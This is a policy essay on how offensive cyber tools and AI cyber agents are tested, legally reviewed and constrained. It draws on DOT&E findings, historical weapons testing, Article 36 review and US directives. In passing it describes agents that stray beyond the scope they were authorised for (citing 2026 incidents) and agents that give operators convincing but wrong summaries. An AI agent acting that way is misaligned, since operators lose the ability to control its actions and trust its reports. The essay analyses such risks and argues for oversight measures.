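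An agent might last longer than such a tool, because it can look for another way in when one flaw disappears. But testers would then know less about what it would do.

### What the Director found on cyber tools

DOT&E has been examining offensive cyber tools for several years. C4ISRNET reported that it took part in more than 10 offensive events in fiscal 2018 and more than a dozen in fiscal 2019, and that it was helping developers and testers make their assessments more realistic.

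The office was blunter in its fiscal 2020 report, where it concluded that tests simulating realistic operations were neither routine nor rigorous enough to give commanders confidence that offensive cyber tools would work as designed. It had observed or assessed seven events that year, involving tools that ranged from small devices for use against terrorists to those for advanced attacks on other states. The pandemic disrupted military exercises, which may explain some of the fall in the number of events, but it doesn't explain the criticism of how the tests were run.

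The office said testers needed better access to people with advanced cyber expertise and to intelligence about targets and their defences. They needed red teams, the specialists who play the adversary, with enough skill and training to imitate a major power. They also lacked ranges for tools that work over radio signals such as Wi-Fi.

For the depot, the shortage of intelligence is probably the worst of these problems. With funding, a government can buy a radio range or train a red team in a year or two. But testers without access to what collectors know about the depot will build a generic logistics network and test the tool on that. Secrecy inside the government may contribute to the shortage, because the people with the best information about a target have good reasons to share it with as few others as possible.

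By fiscal 2025, the office's Cyber Assessment Program was supporting more than 70 events a year, most of them about defending American networks. It counted 12 assessments of "non-kinetic" capabilities, five of them for the command responsible for the Pacific. Those 12 can't be compared with the seven events of fiscal 2020, because the "non-kinetic" category also covers jamming and attacks on satellites. It separately listed three assessments of "cyber tools", without specifying whether these were for attack or defence.

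Some of the work appears more realistic. The programme assessed tools from Cyber Command's special projects staff, the Air Force, the Navy and the Pentagon's research agency, and studied how some of them fitted into rehearsals of joint strikes in the Pacific. It promised to emphasise operational realism in fiscal 2026, having already urged it in fiscal 2019.

One of the four shortages clearly persists. DOT&E reports that its red teams are finding it harder to get into American networks and stay there, and that they need more resources. Their difficulty getting in and staying there may be good news, if it means that defences have improved. It is less welcome for tests of offensive tools, which need people who can convincingly play a skilled foreign opponent.

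The public can't tell how the tools performed, because the office passed its findings to the organisations that had asked for the assessments and published only a list of events. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since an adversary could learn from a published weakness what to fix. But a yearly count of passes and failures, without naming the tools, would reveal very little, and the office already publishes such counts for other systems.

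### An effectiveness manual for cyber tools

The munitions group has been trying to extend its manuals to cyber operations through a program called Cyber Operations Lethality and Effectiveness (COLE). According to DOT&E, COLE lets commanders generate "accredited, quantitative, and predictive effects" of cyber operations. Version 4.1, released in fiscal 2025, lets planners model a network, look for weaknesses and compare courses of action, some of which the software generates.

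The effort also has support from higher levels of the department. According to DOT&E's *FY 2023 Annual Report* (2024), the group was invited to join a department-wide project to modernise targeting, which would combine bombs and missiles with non-kinetic attacks. Planners choosing between bombing the depot's generator and disabling its server would find it very useful to have both estimates in the same form.

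But a figure of 71% for the bomb would rest on drops, detonations and past strikes, while the same figure from COLE would rest on a model of the adversary's network built from intelligence. DOT&E's account of COLE describes new features but gives no figures on how often COLE's predictions have come true. The software now also uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard way to rate the severity of software flaws. Those ratings were not designed to give the probability that a particular tool will work on a particular machine.

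COLE may still be good for comparing options. If a planner tries ten versions of the depot's network and one plan does better in nine of them, that is a reason to prefer it, even if nobody trusts the percentages. Planners could also enter a range instead of a single number for anything they don't know. The result might be "between 20% and 85%", which commanders would dislike but would be more accurate than 71%.

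To do better, the group would need records of cyber operations like its strike records, with a prediction filed before each operation and an outcome afterwards. This is possible at least in principle, since Cyber Command's papers on its campaign against ISIS contain both. Outcomes would be harder to record than for bombs, as the command found in that campaign.

### The cuts of 2025

The office that would check such estimates is now much smaller. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, a memo of 27 May 2025, cut the staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended contractor support within a week. According to the memo, the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

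*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the test office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields. They lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. They also lost secure workspace, which made classified work harder to oversee. The loss of workspace must affect oversight of offensive cyber tools more than oversight of trucks, because most work on cyber tools is classified.

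A letter from members of Congress, released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), adds that authorised civilian posts had fallen from 126 to 30 and the oversight list from 265 programmes to 173. The signatories oppose the cuts in strong terms, but these figures come from the auditors. DOT&E says the list is shorter because it reviewed every programme against set criteria, merged some entries and removed others, and its account and the letter's may both be true.

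A programme gets onto the list if it costs enough, if Congress or the department takes a strong interest in it, or if it provides a critical fighting capability. A cheap prototype of a tool like ECHOTRIBBLE would have to qualify on one of the last two grounds. Staff also told GAO that the armed services might use fast-track purchasing to avoid some operational tests. According to the letter, only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts were on the list in February 2026.

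According to the same letter, the department had taken all the office's unclassified annual reports off its website by 31 July 2026. The public had learned from those reports that tests of offensive cyber tools were not rigorous enough.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The best-known example of the harm poor testing can do is the Mark 14, the US Navy's main submarine torpedo when it entered the Second World War. Each cost about $10,000, so the Navy was reluctant to blow them up. The torpedo had a secret magnetic exploder designed to go off beneath a ship's keel. The Navy's only live tests of the exploder before the war were two shots at an old submarine in 1926. One torpedo passed underneath without exploding.

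Submarine crews in combat reported torpedoes that ran under their targets, blew up early or hit without exploding. The Navy's ordnance bureau at first blamed the crews. In June 1942, Rear Adm. Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines based in Australia, had a crew fire torpedoes through a fishing net. The holes showed that the torpedoes were running about 11 feet too deep.

Earlier tests had missed this for two main reasons. Testers had used practice warheads lighter than real ones, and they had checked the depth with a recorder whose sensor had the same flaw as the torpedo's own, so the two readings agreed. Testing an agent on the same faulty copy it practised on can hide a mistake in the same way.

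Correcting the depth exposed a second fault: the magnetic exploder often went off too soon. When Lockwood's crews switched it off in 1943, they found that the contact exploder tended to jam when a torpedo struck a hull squarely, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to fail. In July 1943, the submarine *Tinosa* stopped a large Japanese tanker and then hit it with one dud after another. Lockwood's staff fired torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii and dropped dummy warheads from a crane onto steel plates. About 70% of the exploders failed in head-on drops, but far fewer failed when the plate was at an angle.

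The Navy took almost two years of war to find and fix all three faults, partly because each had hidden the next. A cyber operation with many steps can have the same problem. If an agent always gets stuck at step 11 on the range, testers learn nothing about steps 12 to 32 until they fix step 11. They can avoid this by also starting some runs from later steps, much as Lockwood's staff tested the exploder by itself.

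Cyber testers have less excuse than the Navy had for testing too little, because they can run a tool hundreds of times without using it up. They are also less likely to learn from use in the field that a tool has failed. A submarine captain can at least see that a ship is still afloat, but an operator whose agent reports success and then removes itself may have to wait for intelligence to find out whether the depot's trucks have stopped.

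### Nuclear warheads

Nuclear weapons show that a state can keep confidence in a weapon for decades without full tests. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, after conducting more than 1,000. Its weapons laboratories then relied on inspection, experiments with parts of the weapon, and computer models that had to reproduce the measurements from past explosions. The laboratory directors report every year on whether the warheads still work.

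Inspectors traditionally withdrew 11 warheads of each type a year and took them apart. If 10% of the warheads of a type had a visible defect, the chance of finding it within two years was about 90% (1 − 0.9^22). This sampling works because warheads of the same type are nearly identical and age slowly.

The laboratories also compare margins with uncertainties. Suppose the first stage of a warhead has to release at least 10 units of energy to set off the second. If the models predict 14 units, give or take 2, the margin of 4 is twice the uncertainty, so the designers can tolerate some ageing or some error in the models. A cyber tool seldom has this kind of margin, because changing one setting can make a working tool useless.

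The comparison is still useful to cyber planners because the laboratories trust their models for warheads close to the designs that were once tested, and are wary of changes that would take a warhead further from those designs. An army makes such a change each time it retrains its agent or swaps its language model. The laboratories also had a thousand measured explosions to check their models against. No comparable archive of cyber operations is publicly known, and there are too few documented cases to make one.

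Aircraft testers do something similar on a smaller scale. DOT&E accepted results from the Joint Simulation Environment for the final 42% of the F-35 fighter's required mission trials. The simulator can show pilots more enemy weapons, and newer ones, than any open-air range. DOT&E accepted the results only after a long validation of the simulator, and warned that the validation would need updating as the aircraft changed. In fiscal 2025 it rejected one test plan and one master plan because the programmes had not set aside enough resources to validate their models.

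The F-35's testers could compare the simulated aircraft with a real one in flight. Like cyber testers, they knew the adversary's defences, the other half of the simulation, only from intelligence. But physics limits what a missile battery's radar can do, and its owner can't replace it overnight.

### Autonomous physical weapons

Drones and other weapons that choose their own actions are the most similar to cyber agents. They also run on learned software that their makers keep updating and opponents try to fool.

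In December 2024 the Pentagon issued its first manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, along with a new general policy on operational and live-fire tests. DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025) calls the manual a starting point for developing best practices. The report also acknowledges that dedicated operational tests alone cannot adequately cover the complexity of software and AI. The new policy therefore calls for testing to begin when a programme starts, use every credible source of data, and continue after a weapon is in service.

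A National Academies committee had reached a similar view in 2023, in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force*. It wanted testing to continue throughout a system's life, because the data a system encounters in use can drift from its training data. It also wanted the Air Force to put one senior officer or official in charge of AI testing.

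Continuous testing suits a drone well because a squadron can fly it in exercises every month, record what it does and send the data to its makers. Such testing would work equally well for a cyber agent that defends the Army's own network. An offensive agent is harder to monitor this way because its real operations are rare and secret, and it may send back few reports. Most of its continuous testing would have to take place on ranges.

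Mistakes too rare to show up in testing can also matter when an automated weapon is used in different surroundings. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. There were thousands of friendly flights for every missile that Iraq fired. A system that mistakes one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile would look excellent in a test with 50 aircraft, but it would have made several such mistakes over Iraq. Likewise, a cyber agent that misidentifies one machine in 10,000 would look perfect on a 20-machine range but might not on a large network.

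The hardware of a physical autonomous weapon limits the harm it can do, a safeguard that cyber agents lack. A drone has limited range and fuel, and with one warhead it can destroy about one target. Testers can therefore work out the largest area in which it could do harm, even if they know nothing about its software. Engineers have to build such limits into a cyber agent, for example as a filter or an expiry time.

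### Where cyber tools are easier to test

Cyber tests are quicker and cheaper to repeat than tests of any of these other weapons. The Navy spent almost 18 months on nine attempts at two StormBreaker test events, while an attempt by a leading AI model on a British range cost about $85. Range staff can restore every machine in minutes, whereas a bomb destroys itself and its target. If something odd happens during a run, testers can start again from the same point, although an agent built on a language model may not repeat what it did.

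Copies of a program are also identical, so an army can test the exact file it will use, except for any new code the agent writes during the operation. It can't do this with bombs, because a test uses up the bomb and others from the same factory differ slightly.

Testers on an isolated range can let a cyber tool do all the damage it can, because the range needs few of the safety limits that constrain tests of other weapons. Crews testing StormBreaker could not release it from the full distance in its requirements, and nobody can set off a nuclear warhead to see whether it works.

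Some cyber effects are also reversible, unlike those of a bomb. An army could switch the depot's server off for two days and then restart it, and if the tool hit a hospital's server by mistake, the same command might restore that one. This lowers the standard of proof that a tool needs, but only as far as the reversal is reliable, so testers have to test the reversal too. Restarting the hospital's server also does not undo the harm to a patient who needed it while it was down.

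The table compares the weapons on the points that decide how much a test is worth.

| Weapon | Target known in advance | Test repeatable | Shelf life | Feedback after use | Possible spread beyond the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided bomb | Usually, at least by class | Yes, but slowly, and each test uses up a bomb | Years, unless countermeasures improve | Good above ground, poor below it | Blast and debris, within distances that planners can estimate |
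| Torpedo | Yes, by class of ship | Yes, at a high cost per live shot | Years | Usually visible to the crew | Little, apart from hitting the wrong ship |
| Nuclear warhead | Yes | Parts only, under a ban on explosive tests | Decades, with inspection | None in war since 1945 | Very wide, and dependent on the weather |
| Autonomous physical weapon | Partly, since it may choose from a class | Yes, but its behaviour can vary | Until an update or a change in enemy tactics | Good if it sends back video | Limited by fuel, range and warhead |
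| Fixed-logic cyber tool | Needs the exact configuration | Yes, cheaply and exactly | Often under six months, longer on equipment that owners rarely update | Often unclear | Worldwide if it copies itself |
| Cyber agent | Partly, since its route is unknown | Yes, cheaply, but runs differ | Unknown, and each update calls for new tests | Often unclear, and partly dependent on its own reports | Worldwide if it copies itself or reaches other networks |

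## Approving use when tests leave gaps

Suppose the agent has completed 300 clean runs on the copy of the depot's network, and the testers have listed everything they couldn't check. A commander must now decide whether to use it, and military lawyers must advise whether that would be lawful. The lawyers first ask whether the army may have such a weapon at all, and later whether it may use the weapon in this attack.

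### Legal review of a weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, Russia and China are parties. The United States is not, but its policy requires lawyers to review new weapons.

The non-binding Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), written by legal experts at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre, applies this duty to cyber operations. Under Rule 110, every state must ensure that its cyber weapons comply with the law that binds it, and parties to the protocol must also carry out the Article 36 review.

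The cyber chapter of the US Law of War Manual also calls for legal review of cyber weapons, but notes that not every cyber capability is a weapon and leaves the details to the armed services. In *Easier Said than Done*, Brown and Metcalf (2014), both former senior legal advisers to US military cyber commands, described how hard it is to turn academic debates over cyber law into concrete advice for commanders. Agents make the definition of a weapon even harder to apply. A program that only maps networks may not be a weapon, but a language-model agent sent to map a network can often delete files there too. Lawyers should therefore classify an agent by what it can do, whatever its current orders are.

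Weapon reviewers mainly ask whether a weapon is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody could use it without breaking the rules of distinction or proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Few weapons fail, because almost any weapon can be used somewhere without harming civilians. Even an agent that moves through every machine it can reach might pass, since an army could use it on an isolated military network.

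The review concerns a weapon's normal expected use, which is harder to describe for an agent than for a bomb. The lawyers need to know which version the testers ran, with what orders and tools, and on what kinds of network. They also need the upper bound on the violation rate, the conditions in which the agent failed, and a list of what nobody tested. No treaty sets a maximum violation rate, so they can't compare the test result with a legal limit.

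### Judging one attack

For the attack on the depot, the lawyers need to know whether the server is a military target, who else depends on it, and what the army gains by stopping the trucks for two days. Suppose the testers put the chance of the agent reaching the hospital's systems at no more than 6%. The lawyers would still need to know what it would do there, because reading a file would do far less harm than shutting down a ward. They would also need to know how well the hospital copes without its computers, which no copy of the depot can show.

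According to the Law of War Manual, a brief, minor disruption of civilians' internet service generally doesn't count in the proportionality assessment. The lawyers might therefore disregard a short loss of internet access at the payroll office, but not the loss of a hospital's patient records.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Cancelling an attack is difficult when the agent has no connection to its operators. If the agent discovers that the target server also runs a hospital's pharmacy, the operators won't know, so only the agent can stop the attack. Lawyers reviewing the tool therefore need evidence that the agent stops in such cases, which ordinary tests of whether an attack succeeds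 don't provide.

### When an agent changes

The commentary to Rule 110 calls for a new review after any significant change to a weapon, but not after minor changes, such as debugging, that leave its effects the same. This works well for fixed-logic tools, because an engineer can show that a correction to one line affects nothing else. Retraining an agent may change its behaviour anywhere, so nobody can show that the rest of its behaviour is unaffected.

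Giving an agent a new tool can also be a significant change, even if the model stays the same. An agent that could only read files becomes a different weapon if engineers let it delete them, so it should have a new review, as should an agent with a different language model. A new target usually calls for a new judgement of the attack rather than another review of the weapon, unless the target lies outside the use the lawyers originally considered.

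Routine retraining is the hardest case. Army Cyber Command's agents retrain after mistakes, and a full legal review each time would take up much of its lawyers' time. A practical solution is for lawyers to review limits that engineers enforce outside the model, such as a list of permitted actions and a filter on addresses. If retraining doesn't change those limits, testers can repeat a fixed set of tests and consult the lawyers only if the results change. The Army would also have to stop the agent from learning during an operation, or it would be using an agent that nobody had reviewed.

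It helps if the army controls when its models change. According to DefenseScoop, Army Cyber Command has avoided commercial frontier models because of cost and concerns about AI governance.

### Directive 3000.09 and the rules that apply instead

The best-known American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the directive defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive requires designs that allow appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

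But the 2023 text excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), an official said they believed the exclusion dated from the original 2012 directive, and said that other policies covered cyber systems.

The directive is now under revision. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that he was concerned a rapid revision could compress testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise human judgement. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't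 Need an Overhaul*. Unless the revision removes the exclusion, the directive won't cover a tool like ECHOTRIBBLE, however much freedom the tool has.

The Department of War's Instruction 3600.03, *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), sets the testing duties for such tools. It took effect on 15 July 2026 and covers any code that uses decision logic to cause an attack effect, including AI. Testers must evaluate a tool before anyone fields or uses it. They choose from a list of more than 20 considerations, including reliability, misuse, collateral damage and "co-optability" (how easily someone else could take over or reuse the tool). They must also record the conditions in which the tool would fail and explain any relevant consideration they didn't test adequately.

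These are good rules, and the duty to explain what was missed is especially useful to lawyers. Ranges are still limited in what they can show, since by the instruction's own table, battle damage is observable only in networks that an adversary owns or controls.

The instruction's weaknesses are in what it leaves to discretion. It promises commanders a "consistent measurable degree of confidence" but sets no figure. Developers and testers must report changes to the tool or its target, but each service's lead organisation decides which changes require new tests. In an emergency, a regional or functional commander may waive "one or more, but not all" of the considerations, and collateral damage can be among those waived. For operations under Cyber Command's authority, its commander must approve the waiver. The request must describe the risk and include a legal review, but it can be for an unlimited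 period. The instruction says that waivers mustn't be used to bypass the framework and that the skipped tests must take place later, but by then the tool may already have done the damage that the tests would have revealed.

The instruction also doesn't cover the National Security Agency's tests of its signals intelligence tools, most activities under intelligence law, unmodified public software, or techniques that use programs already installed on the target. It does cover an agent's own decision logic, but a language-model agent may do much of its work with the target's programs, and nobody can list in advance all the ways it might use them. The instruction has no requirement for human judgement like the one in Directive 3000.09, so a cyber agent could pass every required test without anyone having decided how much freedom it should have.

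### Can planners foresee the effects?

Britain's National Cyber Force, which carries out the country's offensive cyber operations, believes that careful planning can keep them under control. Its *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) describes these operations as accountable, precise and calibrated. The force designs its capabilities to be "predictable and controllable", with risks in proportion to the result it wants. Its staff survey the technical environment before and during an operation, and each plan goes through several stages of approval. Ministers approve its activities, and judges and a parliamentary committee oversee them. On this view, good intelligence and planning can reduce the risk from uncertainty about a network to an acceptable level.

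Others doubt that the effects are predictable enough. In *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, Perkovich and Levite (2017) argue that military operations need weapons whose effects planners can tailor and confirm, while the effects of cyber weapons may be hard to predict with confidence. The National Academies' 2009 report, *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics of U.S. Cyberattack Capabilities*, gives one reason, which is that a cyberattack's indirect effects usually matter more than its direct ones, whereas the reverse is usually true of bombs. The case against delegating choices to software builds on this. A human operator who finds an unexpected hospital server can stop and ask for advice, but an agent working alone has to rely on what it learned elsewhere. Planners probably didn't test the agent's choices in situations they couldn't foresee.

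The two views conflict less than they seem to. The British document describes operations that people plan against targets they have studied, and it doesn't claim that an agent would be equally predictable on an unfamiliar network. The critics can accept that a well-studied target makes an operation safer. The two sides mainly disagree about how often planners know a network well enough, and no public figures exist on that. The National Cyber Force admits that it can be hard to measure an operation's effect on an adversary's ability to achieve its goals. It also prefers to build "blocks of capability" that it can use against many targets with little tailoring. This is efficient, but it means that part of what affects precision changes with every operation.

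Some of the force's supporters now want to give software more freedom. RUSI's *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (2026), a collection from a British defence think tank that the force funded, includes a proposal to replace "precise" with "proportionate" in the force's principles. Operators would receive limits on what counts as proportionate, and within those limits could use autonomous tools that switch from a planned target to a new or fleeting one. The reason given is that planners must start again if an attack misses its only target, and defenders may fix the flaw it relied on within hours.

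Speed is an advantage, but how much the tests can cover depends largely on who judges whether attacking a new target is proportionate. If lawyers have approved ten servers in advance and the agent picks whichever is reachable, the tests can cover all ten. If the agent may attack anything that it judges proportionate, it has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage on a network it doesn't know, which none of the range trials described earlier tested.

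### Keeping a weapon to its target

A cyber weapon can be used with discrimination only if its users can direct it at specific targets and it then causes as little significant harm as possible to everything else.

The first condition depends on identifying the target. An address helps the weapon reach a machine, but the weapon must also check that the machine is the right one, ideally by something unique such as a serial number. Stuxnet checked for a particular configuration of equipment. A weapon can still do harm by clogging networks as it spreads, even if it damages only the right machine.

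The second condition is harder to meet because it depends on connections the weapon may not detect. If a hospital pharmacy also relies on the depot's server, making the weapon more accurate won't protect the pharmacy. Planners have to know about the connection and decide whether the attack is proportionate. They can monitor for harm during the attack, but only in systems they know about.

Good targeting therefore requires far more intelligence than the target's location, and some of it may have to be collected inside the target network. The measures below make the army less reliant on the earlier test, but it still needs that intelligence.

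### A fresh survey and a check on arrival

A survey just before the operation mainly corrects outdated information. In the earlier example with 40 components, the chance that nothing had changed in two months was only about 9%. If collectors record all 40 again the day before the attack, the chance that nothing has changed since rises to 96%. But with the same 2% error rate for each component, the chance that the whole record is right is still only 43%.

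Collectors need access to the network at the right time, and they need to stay hidden, because a defender who notices the survey may change what it recorded. If the agent does the survey itself, commanders also have to trust its report or delay the attack while people check it.

Checking a server's identity on arrival protects against attacking the wrong machine. Suppose the tool compares ten features of the server with the record, and each has a 95% chance of matching if the server is the right one. If all ten must match, the tool will recognise the right server only about 60% of the time. Allowing two mismatches raises this to 99%, but a neighbouring server built from the same disk image might then pass as well. Commanders have to choose between a stricter check, which makes more operations fail, and a looser one, which makes attacks on the wrong machine more likely. Checking one feature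 unique to the target may help more than checking several that other servers share.

For an agent, a separate program should make this check and block the effect if the machine doesn't match. Otherwise the agent might wrongly decide that an exception applies, as the agents in the 2026 incidents did when they interpreted their permission too broadly. The check takes little time, but reading identifying details can expose the tool to defenders. It also doesn't prevent harm to shared services, since the intended server may be one that a hospital also uses.

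One suggestion is for states to mark hospitals' systems with a digital equivalent of the Red Cross symbol. This would help a weapon avoid protected systems that planners had missed, but an adversary could put the same mark on a military server. A weapon that looked for marks would also leave more traces. An army could still treat a mark as a reason to stop and check, so that a false mark would at worst delay the attack or make it fail.

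### Time limits and staged use

A time limit restricts the harm an agent can do after operators lose contact with it or as its survey of the network goes out of date. An agent that stops after six hours can't still be acting a month later, when the network may have changed completely. But the limit may end an operation that was about to succeed, and an agent that relies on the target's clock could stop too early or too late if that clock is wrong.

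A time limit alone is weak protection against a fast agent. The quickest run on AISI's Zero Energy range took just over five hours, so an agent with a six-hour limit could have time to take over a whole network. Limiting how many machines the agent may contact would restrict the harm more directly.

Staged use means trying the tool on a small part of the target first and continuing only if that goes well. This provides some evidence from the real network, which range tests cannot supply. In the earlier example, 100 copies of an agent all misread the same order in 1% of operations. If the army releases them together, it should expect an average of one violation per operation. If it releases one copy first and always notices a violation before sending the rest, the average falls to 0.01. If it notices only half of such violations, the average is about 0.5, so the benefit depends heavily on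 what operators can see.

The first stage could also be a trial in which the agent finds the server and proposes an action but can't carry it out. Commanders would learn which route it took and which server it chose. Operation Glowing Symphony's small live missions served a similar purpose for human operators. But each stage takes time, requires contact with the agent, and gives defenders another chance to notice it. Staged use may be impossible against a target that an army can reach only once.

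### Reversible effects

Mistakes do less harm when their effects can be reversed, but they are no less likely. According to the National Academies, the direct effects of cyberattacks are often highly reversible within a short time. But the indirect effects, which usually matter more, may be irreversible.

An effect that is milder for the target can be worse for systems connected to it. If the server goes down, a well-designed hospital system detects the lost connection and switches to a backup. If the server keeps running but sends late or false data, the hospital may keep using the data without knowing anything is wrong. The National Cyber Force says it often affects adversaries' thinking most by degrading their systems over time rather than shutting them off. When civilians share the server, degrading it may make the collateral effects harder to predict.

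Reversal also requires operators to keep a way into the server or build in a timer that restores it. Defenders may find that access, or restore the server themselves before the two days are up. An army that needs a permanent effect can't use this safeguard.

### Human approval of the last step

Human approval helps most when the agent has found something that nobody tested. Before the agent disables a server, it sends its evidence to an operator, who can compare it with intelligence the agent doesn't have. The operator could then catch a mistaken target or a newly discovered connection to a hospital. Approval at this point can't undo any harm or scope violations the agent caused while reaching the server, so operators might also require approval before the agent enters each new part of the network.

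The operator has to see the machine's responses as well as the agent's summary, because an agent that has mistaken the hospital for the depot will probably write a convincing summary about the depot. Approval also takes time, and the messages may reveal the operation. In a network with no outside connection, approval may be impossible once the agent is inside, which is a serious problem for ECHOTRIBBLE. The army could then approve a specific target and effect before release, but the operator could not respond to what the agent finds.

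People also can't check everything at an agent's speed. Ceder reports that Lt. Gen. Eubank of Army Cyber Command said an agent can do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. If operators must approve hundreds of small actions an hour, they will probably start approving them without much thought. They would do better to concentrate on the few steps that are hard to reverse or that take the agent outside the surveyed area.

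### Who accepts the remaining risk

Someone has to accept the risk that remains after all these measures. At Army Cyber Command, a human still always did so when Eubank spoke in August 2026. According to DefenseScoop, the command's staff meet every day to set limits for their agents and ask which risks a human should answer for and which an agent could. Ceder reports that in October the agent teams were still checking in with human teams daily.

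The command may allow agents more freedom in wartime. In July it held a wargame with executives from 14 technology companies about an AI-driven attack on US military networks in 2027. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that Eubank wanted a "risk acceptance continuum" for agents after the exercise. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, asked whether the situation should determine how involved humans are, since the Army might accept more risk under heavy attack than in peacetime.

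That exercise was about defence, where waiting for a person may let an intruder do more damage and the Army can repair its own network afterwards. The case for giving agents more freedom in wartime is weaker for attack. A defender at war is likely to change its network more often, so surveys of it go out of date faster, and planners have less time to repeat them. A planned attack on a depot can also often wait an hour for approval. If the Army extends its continuum to offensive agents, it should set the limits in peacetime, before a commander with an urgent target has a reason to loosen them.
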